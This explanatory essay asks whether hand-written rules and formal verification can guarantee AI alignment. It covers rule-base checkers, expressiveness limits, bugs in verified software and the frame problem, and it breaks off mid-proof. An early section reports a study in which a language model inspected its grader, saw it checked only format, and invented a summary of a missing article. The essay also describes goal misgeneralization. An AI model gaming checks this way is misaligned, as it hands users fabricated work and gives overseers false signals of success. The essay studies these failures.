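# Can hand-written symbolic knowledge give verifiable guarantees of AI alignment?

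## What would a guarantee from written rules have to show?

In symbolic AI, people write knowledge as facts and rules in a formal language, and a program reasons from them. It was a leading approach early in the field's history, but in the early 2010s neural networks far outperformed it. Neural networks learn from data by adjusting the connections between many simple units, and they underlie today's chatbots. Some researchers still see written rules as a route to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A person can read a rule, and a computer can check every step that a program takes from it. If a system acted only on such rules, its makers could perhaps prove before switching it on that it would never do certain harmful things, which testing cannot prove.

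A symbolic system has two main parts. The knowledge base is the stored collection of facts and rules, and the inference engine is the program that derives conclusions from it. Probably the best-known attempt at a large one is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984 in order to write down common sense. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives an example of what Cyc's engine can derive, which comes down to three lines:

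1. People love their children.
2. Seeing someone you love makes you smile.
3. Therefore, seeing your child makes you smile.

Lines 1 and 2 are premises, or axioms, that somebody typed in. The engine derives line 3 from the form of the premises, so it needs no information about love or smiling. Inference is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The step to line 3 is sound, but line 3 may still be false if a premise is false. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling's objection to Cyc concerns the premises people entered rather than the engine. She objects that not all people love their children, and that seeing something you love doesn't always make you smile.

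### Two failures that a guarantee should rule out

A specification is a formal statement of what a system must or must not do, and a guarantee is a proof that the system meets its specification under stated assumptions. Alignment researchers especially want guarantees against two kinds of failure.

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective or rule while defeating its purpose. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models a folder of short tasks. One task was to summarize an article, but its file was empty. The models knew that a program would loosely check whether every task had an answer in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the program, saw that it checked only format, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. The checker worked as written,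 but it did not test for what an ordinary user would want. Every frontier model in the study gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

Goal misgeneralization is a different problem, in which a learned system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training signal was correct. Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated it with a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. The coin was always at the far end during training, and when the experimenters moved it, the agent still ran to the far end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the case to show that specifying a goal perfectly does not prevent misgeneralization, since the agent was rewarded if and only if it got the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues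 (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that the agent scored nearly the same when the coin was invisible, so it had presumably never used the coin to navigate. Scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough to fix the problem.

### The case for written knowledge

A system whose goal people wrote down cannot misgeneralize in this way, because it never had to guess the goal from examples. This is the strongest point in favour of written knowledge. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary flight-booking assistant that has only three adjustable weights, for a flight's price, its stops and whether it flies at night. A customer, Alice, hates stops above all and also prefers cheap daytime flights, so her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In both training examples she picks a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop.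 Her choices show that she dislikes stops but not how she feels about price or night flights, so the weights 1, −5 and 2 fit them just as well. An assistant that learned those weights would book the worst flight on offer, an expensive one at night. If Alice had written the weights herself, the assistant would not have had to guess them. Readable weights also help, because anyone who read the learned ones would have noticed that the assistant was treating expense as a good thing.

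Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, reports that researchers at Arizona State University tested OpenAI's model o1-preview on block-stacking puzzles in 2024. It solved 97.8% of the standard puzzles but only 23.63% of those that took at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, solved all of them. Language models have improved a great deal since, and the scores matter less now than the planner's guarantee that its answers are correct. Carchidi limits such guarantees to narrow and well-defined domains, and block stacking is about as well defined as a domain can be. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, point out that a machine can represent a formal object with perfect fidelity, but any description of a natural thing leaves something out.

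The advocates differ in how much they want to write by hand. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues for combining symbolic systems with neural networks, and in 2023 he and Lenat set out what language models could learn from Cyc. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, recommends the combination for military and medical decisions because people can follow the symbolic part. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, argues that reasoning over explicit rules stays provably correct for any number of objects, but acknowledges that representing the real world is much harder and carries no guarantees. Other researchers have compared the safety of neural networks with that of inductive logic programming, which learns readable rules from examples. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI want to verify advanced systems against a written model of the world. Ammann (2026),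 in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, proposes using AI to expand mathematical modelling and formal verification.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton holds that systems with more data and computing power have repeatedly outperformed those built on hand-crafted knowledge. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way such networks learn. Both objections concern how well the systems would perform, which matters because a safe system that nobody wants to use would not help much. John Wentworth's objection bears more directly on safety. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he argues that a symbolic model is readable because of its labels, which the program does not use. If random strings replace "rain" and "sprinkler", the program behaves exactly as before, but a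 reader can no longer follow it. One commenter replied that a model with five unlabelled parts is still easier to understand than one with five thousand. That seems right, so readability depends on size as well as notation.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* credits the computer scientist Barry Boehm with summarizing verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" In *the difference between verification and validation* (2010), which draws on guidance he wrote for NASA, Easterbrook describes verification as checking that the software meets its specification, and validation as checking that the specification captures what the customer needs. For an AI system that reasons about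 the world, validation also has to cover the model of the world behind the specification. Easterbrook thinks, though he gives no figures, that most software-related accidents result from a failure of validation, in which the software did the wrong thing in a situation its developers should have foreseen.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, describe a verification theorem about an agent as showing that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. An agent with such a theorem can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Its requirement should have been about the state of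 the floor. Nobody can prove a specification right the way one proves a program right, because "desirable" has no formal definition to prove it against, and any definition someone supplied would be another specification that needed validation.

### A hospital robot and six conditions

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines and linen between wards, and its engineers write a few rules. The robot must take each item to the ward on its label, give way to people and beds, and stay out of operating theatres. It must return to its charger when the battery runs low, and it must never block a fire exit.

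The last rule needs a definition before a program can use it. The engineers decide that to block a door is to stand within one metre of it for more than ten seconds, and they write, for every door d and every position p:

FireExit(d) AND WithinOneMetre(p, d) → NOT MayWait(p)

They also enter a map, which includes the fact FireExit(door 7). They then prove a theorem of the form Russell and colleagues describe: if the map shows every fire exit in its true place, the robot reads its own position correctly, and it can always move when it tries to, then the robot never stands within one metre of a fire exit for more than ten seconds.

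For this theorem to keep the exits clear in the actual building, six things have to hold.

1. The inference is sound. The engine concludes that the robot may not wait beside door 7, and it never draws a conclusion that fails to follow from the rules and the map.
2. The axioms are true. Door 7 is a fire exit and stands where the map puts it. If builders wall it up, an axiom becomes false without anyone touching the program.
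3. The axioms cover everything relevant. Coverage is how much of the knowledge relevant to a task the knowledge base contains. If nobody enters a new exit, every statement on the map may still be true, but no rule protects that door. Logical completeness is something else, the ability to derive everything that follows from the premises. A complete engine still derives nothing about a door that its premises leave out.
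4. The symbols track what they name. To the engine, FireExit is a string of characters. Something outside the logic, a surveyor or a camera, has to attach it to the right doors.
5. The specification says what people want. A robot that waits beside door 7 for nine seconds, rolls away and comes straight back obeys the rule to the letter, and it would still be in the way of people running from a fire.
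6. The system acts only as the rules permit. If a neural network drives the wheels and treats the rules as advice, the engineers have proved something about the rules and nothing about the robot.

Once a logician has proved that an engine's methods of inference are sound, they are sound for any premises. The theorem assumes truth, coverage and the link between symbols and things as its φ. Whether the specification matches what people want depends on choosing the right ψ. Of these remaining conditions, only the last can be partly proved, since engineers can verify the program that turns conclusions into commands but still have to trust the hardware.

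The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how far formal proof can go in practice. Its machine-checked proof extends down to the C code and, on some processors, to the binary. *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions, including that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct, and that some 1,200 lines of start-up code initialise the kernel correctly. The developers advise anyone who worries about the proof to worry about the assumptions, because these are "much more likely to cause problems". Elsewhere, the seL4 project adds that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not cover.

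Proofs are becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. The theorems establish that the programs don't crash, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover only particular entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Whether a library does what its users need still has to be validated, and easier proofs don't make that validation easier.

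Davis and colleagues argue that every description of the natural world omits something, so any system that reasons about the world broadly enough will end up with false beliefs, however careful its logic. Sound inference only ensures that the errors don't come from the inference itself. The argument is convincing for a system that has to reason about all of ordinary life. It is weaker for a system like a delivery robot, because Davis and colleagues also allow that a well-chosen representation can minimize, and perhaps even eliminate, error on a specific task.

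### Moving a failure and removing it

Suppose the hospital's previous robot had learned by trial and error to keep clear of green signs instead of fire exits, so it parked across an exit in a wing without green signs. The hospital replaces it with the rule-following robot, which doesn't have this habit. A year later, builders open a new exit in the same wing, nobody updates the map, and the new robot parks across that exit. People in the wing are in the same danger as before, but the cause is now a gap in the knowledge base rather than something a network learned. To prevent this failure, the hospital would need a robot that blocks no exit in any situation it will actually meet.

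The engineers might use a camera to recognize exits, so that no one has to keep the map up to date. But the camera's software learns from examples, and it can go wrong much as the coin-collecting agent did. Shah and colleagues cite a system for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. If the camera's software had learned to detect green signs instead of exits, it would label them FireExit, repeating the old robot's mistake, and every derivation from that label would still be sound.

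Moving a failure can be worthwhile if it makes the failure easier to find. A fire officer can find an exit missing from the map by walking the corridors with a printout, but nobody can check a learned behavior spread across a network's connections that way. The seL4 developers defend their assumptions similarly, arguing that a short explicit list leaves far less to trust than many thousands of lines of code. Their list has seven entries and covers a kernel on a known type of processor. A robot that shares its corridors with patients, visitors and builders would need a longer list, and it is not clear that anyone could complete it.

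## What can be proved about a set of rules?

A program can find some faults in a rule base before anyone runs the system, just by comparing the rules with one another. In 1982 researchers at Stanford University described a program of this kind, probably the first. They wrote it for ONCOCIN, an expert system (a program that applies a specialist's rules) that advised doctors on treating cancer patients in clinical trials. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, give two reasons for wanting such a checker. Even hundreds of test cases rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of errors, and a checker can start work while the rest of the system is unfinished. It looks for four faults:

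- Two rules conflict if they apply in the same situation and give different results.
- Two rules are redundant if they apply in the same situation and give the same result. This may do no harm until someone corrects one of them and forgets the other.
- One rule subsumes another if both give the same result but the other has extra conditions, so that it adds nothing.
- A rule is missing if some situation calls for a result and no rule supplies one.

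Later programs also looked for circular chains of rules. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes one such program, CHECK, which Lockheed's expert systems used. Preece gives a small example of circularity in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*. One rule concludes that anyone with a degree is a graduate, and another that any graduate has a degree. Both rules are true, but a program that works backwards from the question "Is Ann a graduate?" can loop between them forever.

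### A table with eight cases

ONCOCIN's checker groups the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one type of chemotherapy. It then builds a table of every possible combination of values for the conditions in those rules. Suwa and colleagues print the table for the drug Cytoxan in a chemotherapy called CVP. The rules use three conditions with two values each, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

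| Case | Blood counts allow full dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle since major radiation? | Dose under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 250 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | 250, reduced for blood counts (two rules agree) |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Previous dose plus 50 |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No rule |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | 250 or previous dose, whichever is lower |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Conflict: the dose in case 5, or that dose reduced for blood counts |
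| 7 | Yes | No | No | Previous dose plus 50 |
| 8 | No | No | No | No rule |

The rules cover six of the eight cases. The other two are really one gap, because no rule covers a patient whose blood counts call for a lower dose and who has not just had radiation, whichever cycle of chemotherapy it is. The conflict in case 6 looks more dangerous. One rule reduces the dose for a patient with poor blood counts and the other doesn't. ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, so the dose would depend on which rule it tried first.

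Once the builders have fixed these faults, the table proves that the rules give exactly one dose for every combination of the three conditions, but not that the dose is right. If someone had typed 2,500 instead of 250 into the rule for case 1, the checker would have flagged the same cases as before.

Suwa and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that the checker suggested rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. According to Preece, a later checker called KB-Reducer found various faults in seven systems at Boeing, and his own program, COVER, found faults in systems from NASA, Bell Canada, 3M and the British health services. The simplest checks found the most faults. Checkers can also flag things that aren't faults. ONCOCIN's checker once proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no medical sense, but this helped the builders notice that several of their yes/no conditions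 were really different values of a single condition.

Even a check for conflicts can depend on facts that people supply. Lockheed's checker EVA could detect by itself that some rules would make a patient both male and not male. To detect a patient who was both male and pregnant, it needed a separate declaration that the two were incompatible. Such declarations can be wrong. In one of Preece's examples, the experts have declared that nobody is both staff and a student, so the checker flags two rules that make an enrolled teaching assistant both. At many universities an enrolled teaching assistant is both, so the error would be in the declaration.

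### Cases that nobody listed

Thirty yes/no conditions give 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. A computer can go through them all, but no doctor can read a table that long, and every ten further conditions make it about a thousand times longer. ONCOCIN's builders kept their tables short by treating each quantity and context separately. If 30 conditions fall into ten independent groups of three, there are only 10 × 8 = 80 cases to read. This works only if the groups are independent, which the people who divide up the rules have to judge.

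KB-Reducer instead built only the combinations of findings that the rules distinguish. It took ten hours of computing and about 35,000 combinations to check 570 rules. Each finding can be present, absent or not mentioned, so in the worst case it would need 3ⁿ combinations for n findings, or about 847 billion for 25 findings. Its developer, Allen Ginsberg, argued that nobody would write enough rules to draw so many distinctions, and none of the Boeing systems came near the worst case. The computing needed for checking therefore seems manageable for rule bases that people write by hand.

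A more serious problem is that the columns of the table come from the rules. Suppose the right dose of Cytoxan also depends on how well the patient's kidneys work, but no rule mentions kidneys. The table then has no column for them, and the checker reports no gap. Adding the column would not help much. A rule that doesn't mention kidneys applies whether they work well or not, so the six covered cases would become twelve, some with the wrong dose. Preece calls this a fundamental limitation of all such checkers, which can inspect only the form of the existing rules and have no access to the real world. They would not detect that the hospital robot's map in the previous section is missing a fire exit, because there is no fact about that door to compare with anything.

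But a rule base may not need to cover everything to be safe. Preece describes a proposal by the computer scientist John Rushby to separate what a system should ideally do from the minimum it must do, including what it must never do. A hospital that can't define the best dose for every patient may still be able to define a maximum. Its engineers could then try to prove that no sequence of rules leads to a higher dose, even if the rules contain other mistakes. This is probably the best use of proof here, because the requirement is short enough for a doctor to check and the proof covers cases that nobody thought to test.

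When Preece wrote in the 1990s, most such proofs were for toy programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses and one that packs groceries into bags, and even these proofs took a great deal of effort. Researchers have since verified programs that choose between written ethical rules, and AI can now write proofs for whole software libraries. Preece also reports serious difficulty in obtaining formal requirements that a program could be proved to meet.

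### Why a richer language is harder to reason in

The Cytoxan rules are easy to check partly because they are simple. Engineers who want to describe more of the world need a language that can express more, but Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argue that the more a language can express, the harder it is to work out what follows from statements in it.

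Questions about a plain database are among the easiest to answer. Their example is a list of university courses in which two belong to the computer science department. To find out how many courses the department offers, a program only has to count them. Now suppose the list also records that csc148 or csc149 or both are computer science courses, and that csc373 is the only course in the department with an odd number. The answer is then three, because csc149's odd number rules it out, so csc148 must be the third course. A program has to reason through the alternatives to find this, and a plain database can't store the "or".

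Levesque and Brachman conclude that a language's expressive power lies largely in what it lets people leave unsaid. Someone who knows that either door 7 or door 8 is locked, but not which, can't record this in a plain list of locked doors without guessing. Counting the locked doors also requires assuming that the list is complete, so that any door not on it is unlocked. If a hospital's map works this way and a fire exit is missing from it, the engine will infer that the door is not a fire exit instead of leaving the question open. The simple language makes inference fast and reliable, but it forces the people who write in it to assert more than they know.

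Propositional logic joins true-or-false statements with AND, OR and NOT. A program can always determine what follows from a set of these statements by checking a finite number of cases, so it will eventually finish. But the problem is co-NP-complete, so unless P = NP, which is an open question, no method can solve every instance in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Many practical instances are much easier than the worst ones.

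Description logics are languages for defining categories and the relations between them. A program using one typically has to decide whether one category includes another. For example, "person each of whose male friends is a doctor" includes "person each of whose friends is a doctor", since anyone who fits the second description fits the first. Brachman and Levesque compared two small description logics in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (1984) and still used them as a teaching example in *The Tradeoff between Expressiveness and Tractability* (2005). In the smaller one, a program can decide every such question in time at most proportional to the square of the descriptions' length. The larger one adds one operator, which restricts a relation to things of a certain type, so that "child" and "male" give "son".

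That operator makes the problem at least as hard as propositional reasoning. Brachman and Levesque proved this by rewriting any propositional problem (in a standard form) as a question about two categories, so a fast method for categories would also be a fast method for propositional logic. They call the sudden jump in difficulty a "computational cliff". Two other operators that looked just as risky, one for "at least n" and one for chains such as "child of a child", caused no such jump.

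First-order logic adds "every" and "some", and it is undecidable, which means no program can determine, for every statement, whether it follows from a given set of premises. A systematic search for a proof will eventually find one if the statement follows, but may never end if it doesn't. This limit is a theorem, so faster computers and better AI provers can't remove it.

Undecidability may not matter for the hospital robot. Its fire-exit rule applies to "every door", but the building has a finite number of doors, and the engineers can divide the floor into a finite grid. This lets them replace the general rule with a long list of propositional ones. A system that reasons about people, plans and future events can't as easily list everything it might have to consider.

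The obvious remedy is a time limit, after which the engine answers "unknown". Levesque and Brachman accept that answering "unknown" is much less serious than answering "yes" when the truth is "no", but they object that nobody can then specify simply which questions the engine will answer. For safety, the designers also have to decide what the system does after an "unknown". Stopping might be unsafe for a robot, because it could be next to door 7 at the time.

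### Rules that a program learns

Programs can learn some rules, so people don't have to write them all. In inductive logic programming, a program takes background knowledge and examples of what a concept should include and exclude, then searches for rules that fit. Researchers who compared this method with neural networks counted a system as safe if its goals are correct, it acts on them robustly, and people have good grounds for believing both. They found that learned rules have several advantages, at least on problems that suit them.

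People can add a requirement to the background knowledge, and a learner that enforces consistency then can't produce rules that contradict it. Checking the finished rules is often easy too. An engineer adds the negation of the requirement to the rules and runs the engine, and if a contradiction follows, the rules guarantee the requirement. In general, this kind of verification is NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks, so the advantage of logic programs is practical. People can also repair learned rules by adding or deleting a line, without retraining the system. In a small experiment with 16 people, those who could read the learned program could apply a concept they had not managed to work out themselves.

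The robustness results are more mixed. Renaming the symbols or repeating an example makes no difference to what the program learns, but changing a single example from "include" to "exclude" can change the rules completely. Versions of the method that tolerate errors in the data treat requirements that people state through examples as preferences, and may break them. The researchers also doubted that anyone could write human values in first-order logic, because values depend on context and people disagree about them.

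The method's main limitation is that it needs data already in symbols. It can learn from a table of doors and their properties, but not from a camera image. On almost all other tasks it performed far worse than neural networks, and systems that combined the two tended to lose the properties that made the rules attractive.

The researchers therefore suggested using the method to write specifications. People would supply examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, the program would propose rules, and people would correct them before giving them to a more capable system. If every fire exit in the examples had a green sign, the program could repeat the earlier robot's mistake, but a fire officer who noticed the faulty rule could delete it.

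### Bugs in verified software

All of this concerns what people can prove in principle. Evidence of how well proofs hold up in practice comes from ordinary software, where researchers have looked for bugs in programs with machine-checked proofs.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. They generated random valid programs, translated each one with several compilers, and ran the translated versions. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, that compiler had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams.

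One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that much of it translates correctly. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in it that silently produced wrong code, all in an early stage of translation that the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. They also found a handful of crashes. The main developer then extended the proof to more of the early stage. The new version was the only compiler the testers could not get to produce wrong code, after about six years of processor time spent trying.

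Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months on three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The systems were IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, all research prototypes, and the study found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connection between the proved code and the operating system or network | 11 | Chapar relied on the network never to duplicate messages, but used a type of connection that can |
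| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar test program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the prover had crashed |

None of the bugs was a mistake in the intricate protocols that keep the computers in agreement, which the developers had mainly set out to prove correct. One bug was in code that a tool had generated from proved code. If one of Verdi's computers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of a certain type of memory and crashed. The proof had not covered memory use, so this bug too came from an assumption that failed. Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since those systems are much larger and have far more users. Even so, a deliberate search found no protocol bugs in the proved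 systems, which is good evidence that the proofs worked.

In both studies, the bugs lay almost entirely in the assumptions and the unproved code around the proofs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a reliable inference engine, but less so for a knowledge base about hospitals or people, where the assumptions make up most of the system. Even with compilers and protocols, which have unusually exact descriptions of what they should do, people disagreed about the requirements. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once, although the program did so. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this protection, and the altered program still passed verification. They called the omission from the specification a bug, but the developers disagreed because they understood the requirement differently.

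That experiment also suggests testing a specification by breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes at random. On three parts of IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the part, to remove the protection without making the proof fail. The hospital's engineers could use the same method to look for loopholes in their fire-exit rule, such as the nine-second one.

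## Can rules state everything an action leaves unchanged?

The map and the fire-exit rule describe a hospital in which nothing moves. Once the robot starts making deliveries, its engineers also need rules about change, so the engine can work out what will be true after each action. It is usually easy to write down what an action changes, but harder to write down everything it leaves unchanged. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem, and they spent more than twenty years on it.

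In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. They used the situation calculus, a logical language for actions that McCarthy had introduced in 1963. They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe all of that, so people write down only some facts about it. A fact that actions can change, such as whether a door is open, is called a fluent, and each fluent is written with the name of the situation it applies to. The expression do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s.

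Suppose the robot is in the pharmacy with a box of insulin, and the engineers write:

- At(robot, pharmacy, S₀)
- Holding(insulin, S₀)
- At(robot, p, do(GoTo(p), s))

The last line is an effect axiom. It means that after the robot goes to a place p, it is at p. The engine can derive that the robot will reach ward 3, but not that it will still be holding the insulin. All three lines would still be true if the insulin vanished on the way, so a sound engine can't rule that out.

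McCarthy and Hayes ran into this when they tried to prove that a plan for making a phone call would work. As Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, recounts, their axioms covered looking up a number and dialling it, but left open whether looking up the number might make the telephone disappear. They had to add that it doesn't. Such additions are called frame axioms, and for the insulin the engineers need two:

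- Holding(x, s) → Holding(x, do(GoTo(p), s))
- NOT Holding(x, s) → NOT Holding(x, do(GoTo(p), s))

Suppose the robot has 10 actions, the engineers keep track of 50 fluents, and each action changes 2 of them. Of the 10 × 50 = 500 pairs of an action and a fluent, the action changes the fluent in 20 and leaves it unchanged in 480. Each of the 480 needs one axiom for staying true and one for staying false, which makes 960 frame axioms, compared with about 20 axioms for the effects. With 100 actions and 500 fluents, and each action still changing 2 fluents, there are 99,600 frame axioms.

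A computer can easily store that many axioms, but people have to write and check them. Schubert notes that Robert Kowalski had shown in 1979 how to shorten the list by combining everything that one action leaves unchanged into a single statement. Schubert's more basic objection is that many frame axioms are false wherever more than one person or machine is acting. For example, while someone looks up a phone number, the person they want to call may go out. In the hospital, a nurse may take the insulin off the robot while it is on its way to ward 3.

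### Assuming that as little as possible changes

People get by without frame axioms because they assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Murray Shanahan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, calls this the common sense law of inertia. It is a default rule, which holds unless a known fact makes an exception. For example, moving an object doesn't change its colour unless someone moves it into a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In a logic with defaults, a new fact can overturn a conclusion, so a safety proof that relies on defaults can fail if the system lacks a relevant fact.

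McCarthy's proposal, called circumscription, replaced the frame axioms with one general axiom:

Holds(f, s) AND NOT Abnormal(f, a, s) → Holds(f, do(a, s))

In words, a fact f survives an action a unless something about f is abnormal when a happens. The engine then assumes as few abnormalities as it can. A model is a way things could be that makes every axiom true, and it is minimal if none of its abnormalities could be removed without violating an axiom. The engine accepts a conclusion only if it is true in every minimal model. This works for the insulin. The axioms don't require an abnormality in which the robot loses the box, so the robot arrives with it in every minimal model.

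Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that the method fails on a story with only three events. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person with it. The example became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. It has four axioms:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
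3. If the gun is loaded, shooting it kills the person, and this counts as an abnormality in the person's being alive.
4. Facts survive events unless there is an abnormality (the general axiom above).

Everyone expects the person to die. But the axioms have two minimal models:

| | Expected model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Alive | Alive |
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
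| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The only abnormality | The person stops being alive at the shot | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

The unwanted model comes from reasoning backwards. If nothing is abnormal about the shot, the person survives it. By axiom 3, the gun then can't have been loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded before the wait, so by axiom 4 something abnormal happened to it during the wait. This model is strange, but it breaks no axiom and has one abnormality, the same number as the expected one. No model has fewer, because either the gun is still loaded at the time of the shot, which produces an abnormality under axiom 3, or it has stopped being loaded, which produces one under axiom 4. The engine can therefore conclude only that the person ends up alive or dead.

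Yoav Shoham suggested preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which selects the expected story. Hanks and McDermott replied that this rule would be poor if several years passed before the shot, since the gun would probably no longer be loaded. They also objected that people have to know the right answer before they can choose a preference that produces it.

The danger of such a weak conclusion depends on how the system uses it. A robot would fire the gun if it avoids only the actions it can prove harmful, but not if it must first prove that nobody will be hurt.

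Minimizing change can also produce conclusions that are too strong, which is worse for a cautious robot. Schubert considers a robot that drops an object without knowing whether it is fragile. If the object is fragile, it breaks. Fewer things change if it doesn't break, so the engine derives that the object is intact and therefore not fragile. If the object were a glass vial of insulin, the engine would have "proved" that the vial was fit to deliver.

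### Listing the causes of each change

A better method is to list every action that could cause a given change, rather than everything each action leaves unchanged. Andrew Haas proposed this in 1987, and Schubert developed it under the name "explanation closure". If the robot is holding the box of insulin in one situation and not in the next, it must have put the box down or dropped it. Going to ward 3 is neither of these, so the robot still has the box when it arrives. The engine also needs axioms stating that going is a different action from putting down or dropping, or it couldn't rule out that "going" is another name for dropping.

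In 1991 Raymond Reiter combined the effects and the explanations into a single successor state axiom for each fluent F:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ (a makes F true in s) OR (F(s) AND NOT (a makes F false in s))

The double arrow means "exactly when". A fluent is true after an action exactly when the action makes it true, or it was true before and the action doesn't make it false. For the robot's cargo, this becomes:

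Holding(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = PickUp(x) OR (Holding(x, s) AND a ≠ PutDown(x) AND a ≠ Drop(x))

The hospital has 50 fluents, so it needs 50 of these axioms, which replace both the 960 frame axioms and the effect axioms. They are not very long, because together they cover only the 20 effects. The larger robot with 100 actions would need 500 axioms instead of 99,600.

The method also gives the expected answer to the Yale shooting problem. Suppose a gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action loaded it, or it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. Waiting does not unload the gun, so it is still loaded when it is fired, and the person dies. The proof uses only classical logic, without defaults. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (Schubert, 1994) later applied explanation closure to about a dozen standard test problems, including this one.

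Explanation closure also lets engineers leave a question open when they don't know the answer. In another of Schubert's examples, a robot goes to stand next to one of two adjacent windows. Depending on where it stops, it may also end up next to the other one. Schubert rejects simply assuming that it won't, and asks readers to imagine that the second window has no blinds and a sniper is watching it. The hospital robot faces the same uncertainty when it goes to a bed near door 7. Schubert's axiom allows the robot to come next to an object only by going to something that is not remote from that object. If the bed is remote from the exit, the engine can prove that the robot stays clear of the exit. If it isn't, the engine proves nothing either way, and the engineers know they have to give the robot a more exact position.

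Reasoning can still be slow with fewer axioms. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, says that successor state axioms solve the problem of representing what stays the same, but not the problem of inferring it. In a 20-step delivery, a simple engine would apply 50 axioms at each step, or 1,000 applications in all, to find at most 40 changes. Many planning programs instead update only the facts that an action changes. Schubert showed that this shortcut can be sound if explanation closure axioms support it.

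### A proof with a missing cause

A successor state axiom is true only if its list of causes is complete. In the hospital example, the lists can't be complete. Ten actions that change two fluents each can change at most 20 fluents, so there are at least 30 that the robot never affects. For each of these, the axiom reduces to F(do(a, s)) ↔ F(s), which means the fluent never changes. But the engineers track these fluents because nurses, patients and builders change them, and the lists include none of those people's actions.

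A missing cause can produce a false proof of safety. Suppose door 7, the fire exit, opens off a small lobby between doors 8 and 9. Every spot in the lobby is within a metre of the exit, so the robot has to get through in ten seconds. It can open and close doors 8 and 9 by radio, and the engineers write:

Open(d, do(a, s)) ↔ a = OpenDoor(d) OR (Open(d, s) AND a ≠ CloseDoor(d))

Their original theorem simply assumed that the robot can always move when it tries to. Now they think they can prove it for the lobby:

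1. The robot enters through door 8 only if door 9, on the far side, is open.
2. Entering the lobby is not the same action as closing door 9.
3. By the axiom, door 9 is still open when the robot is inside.
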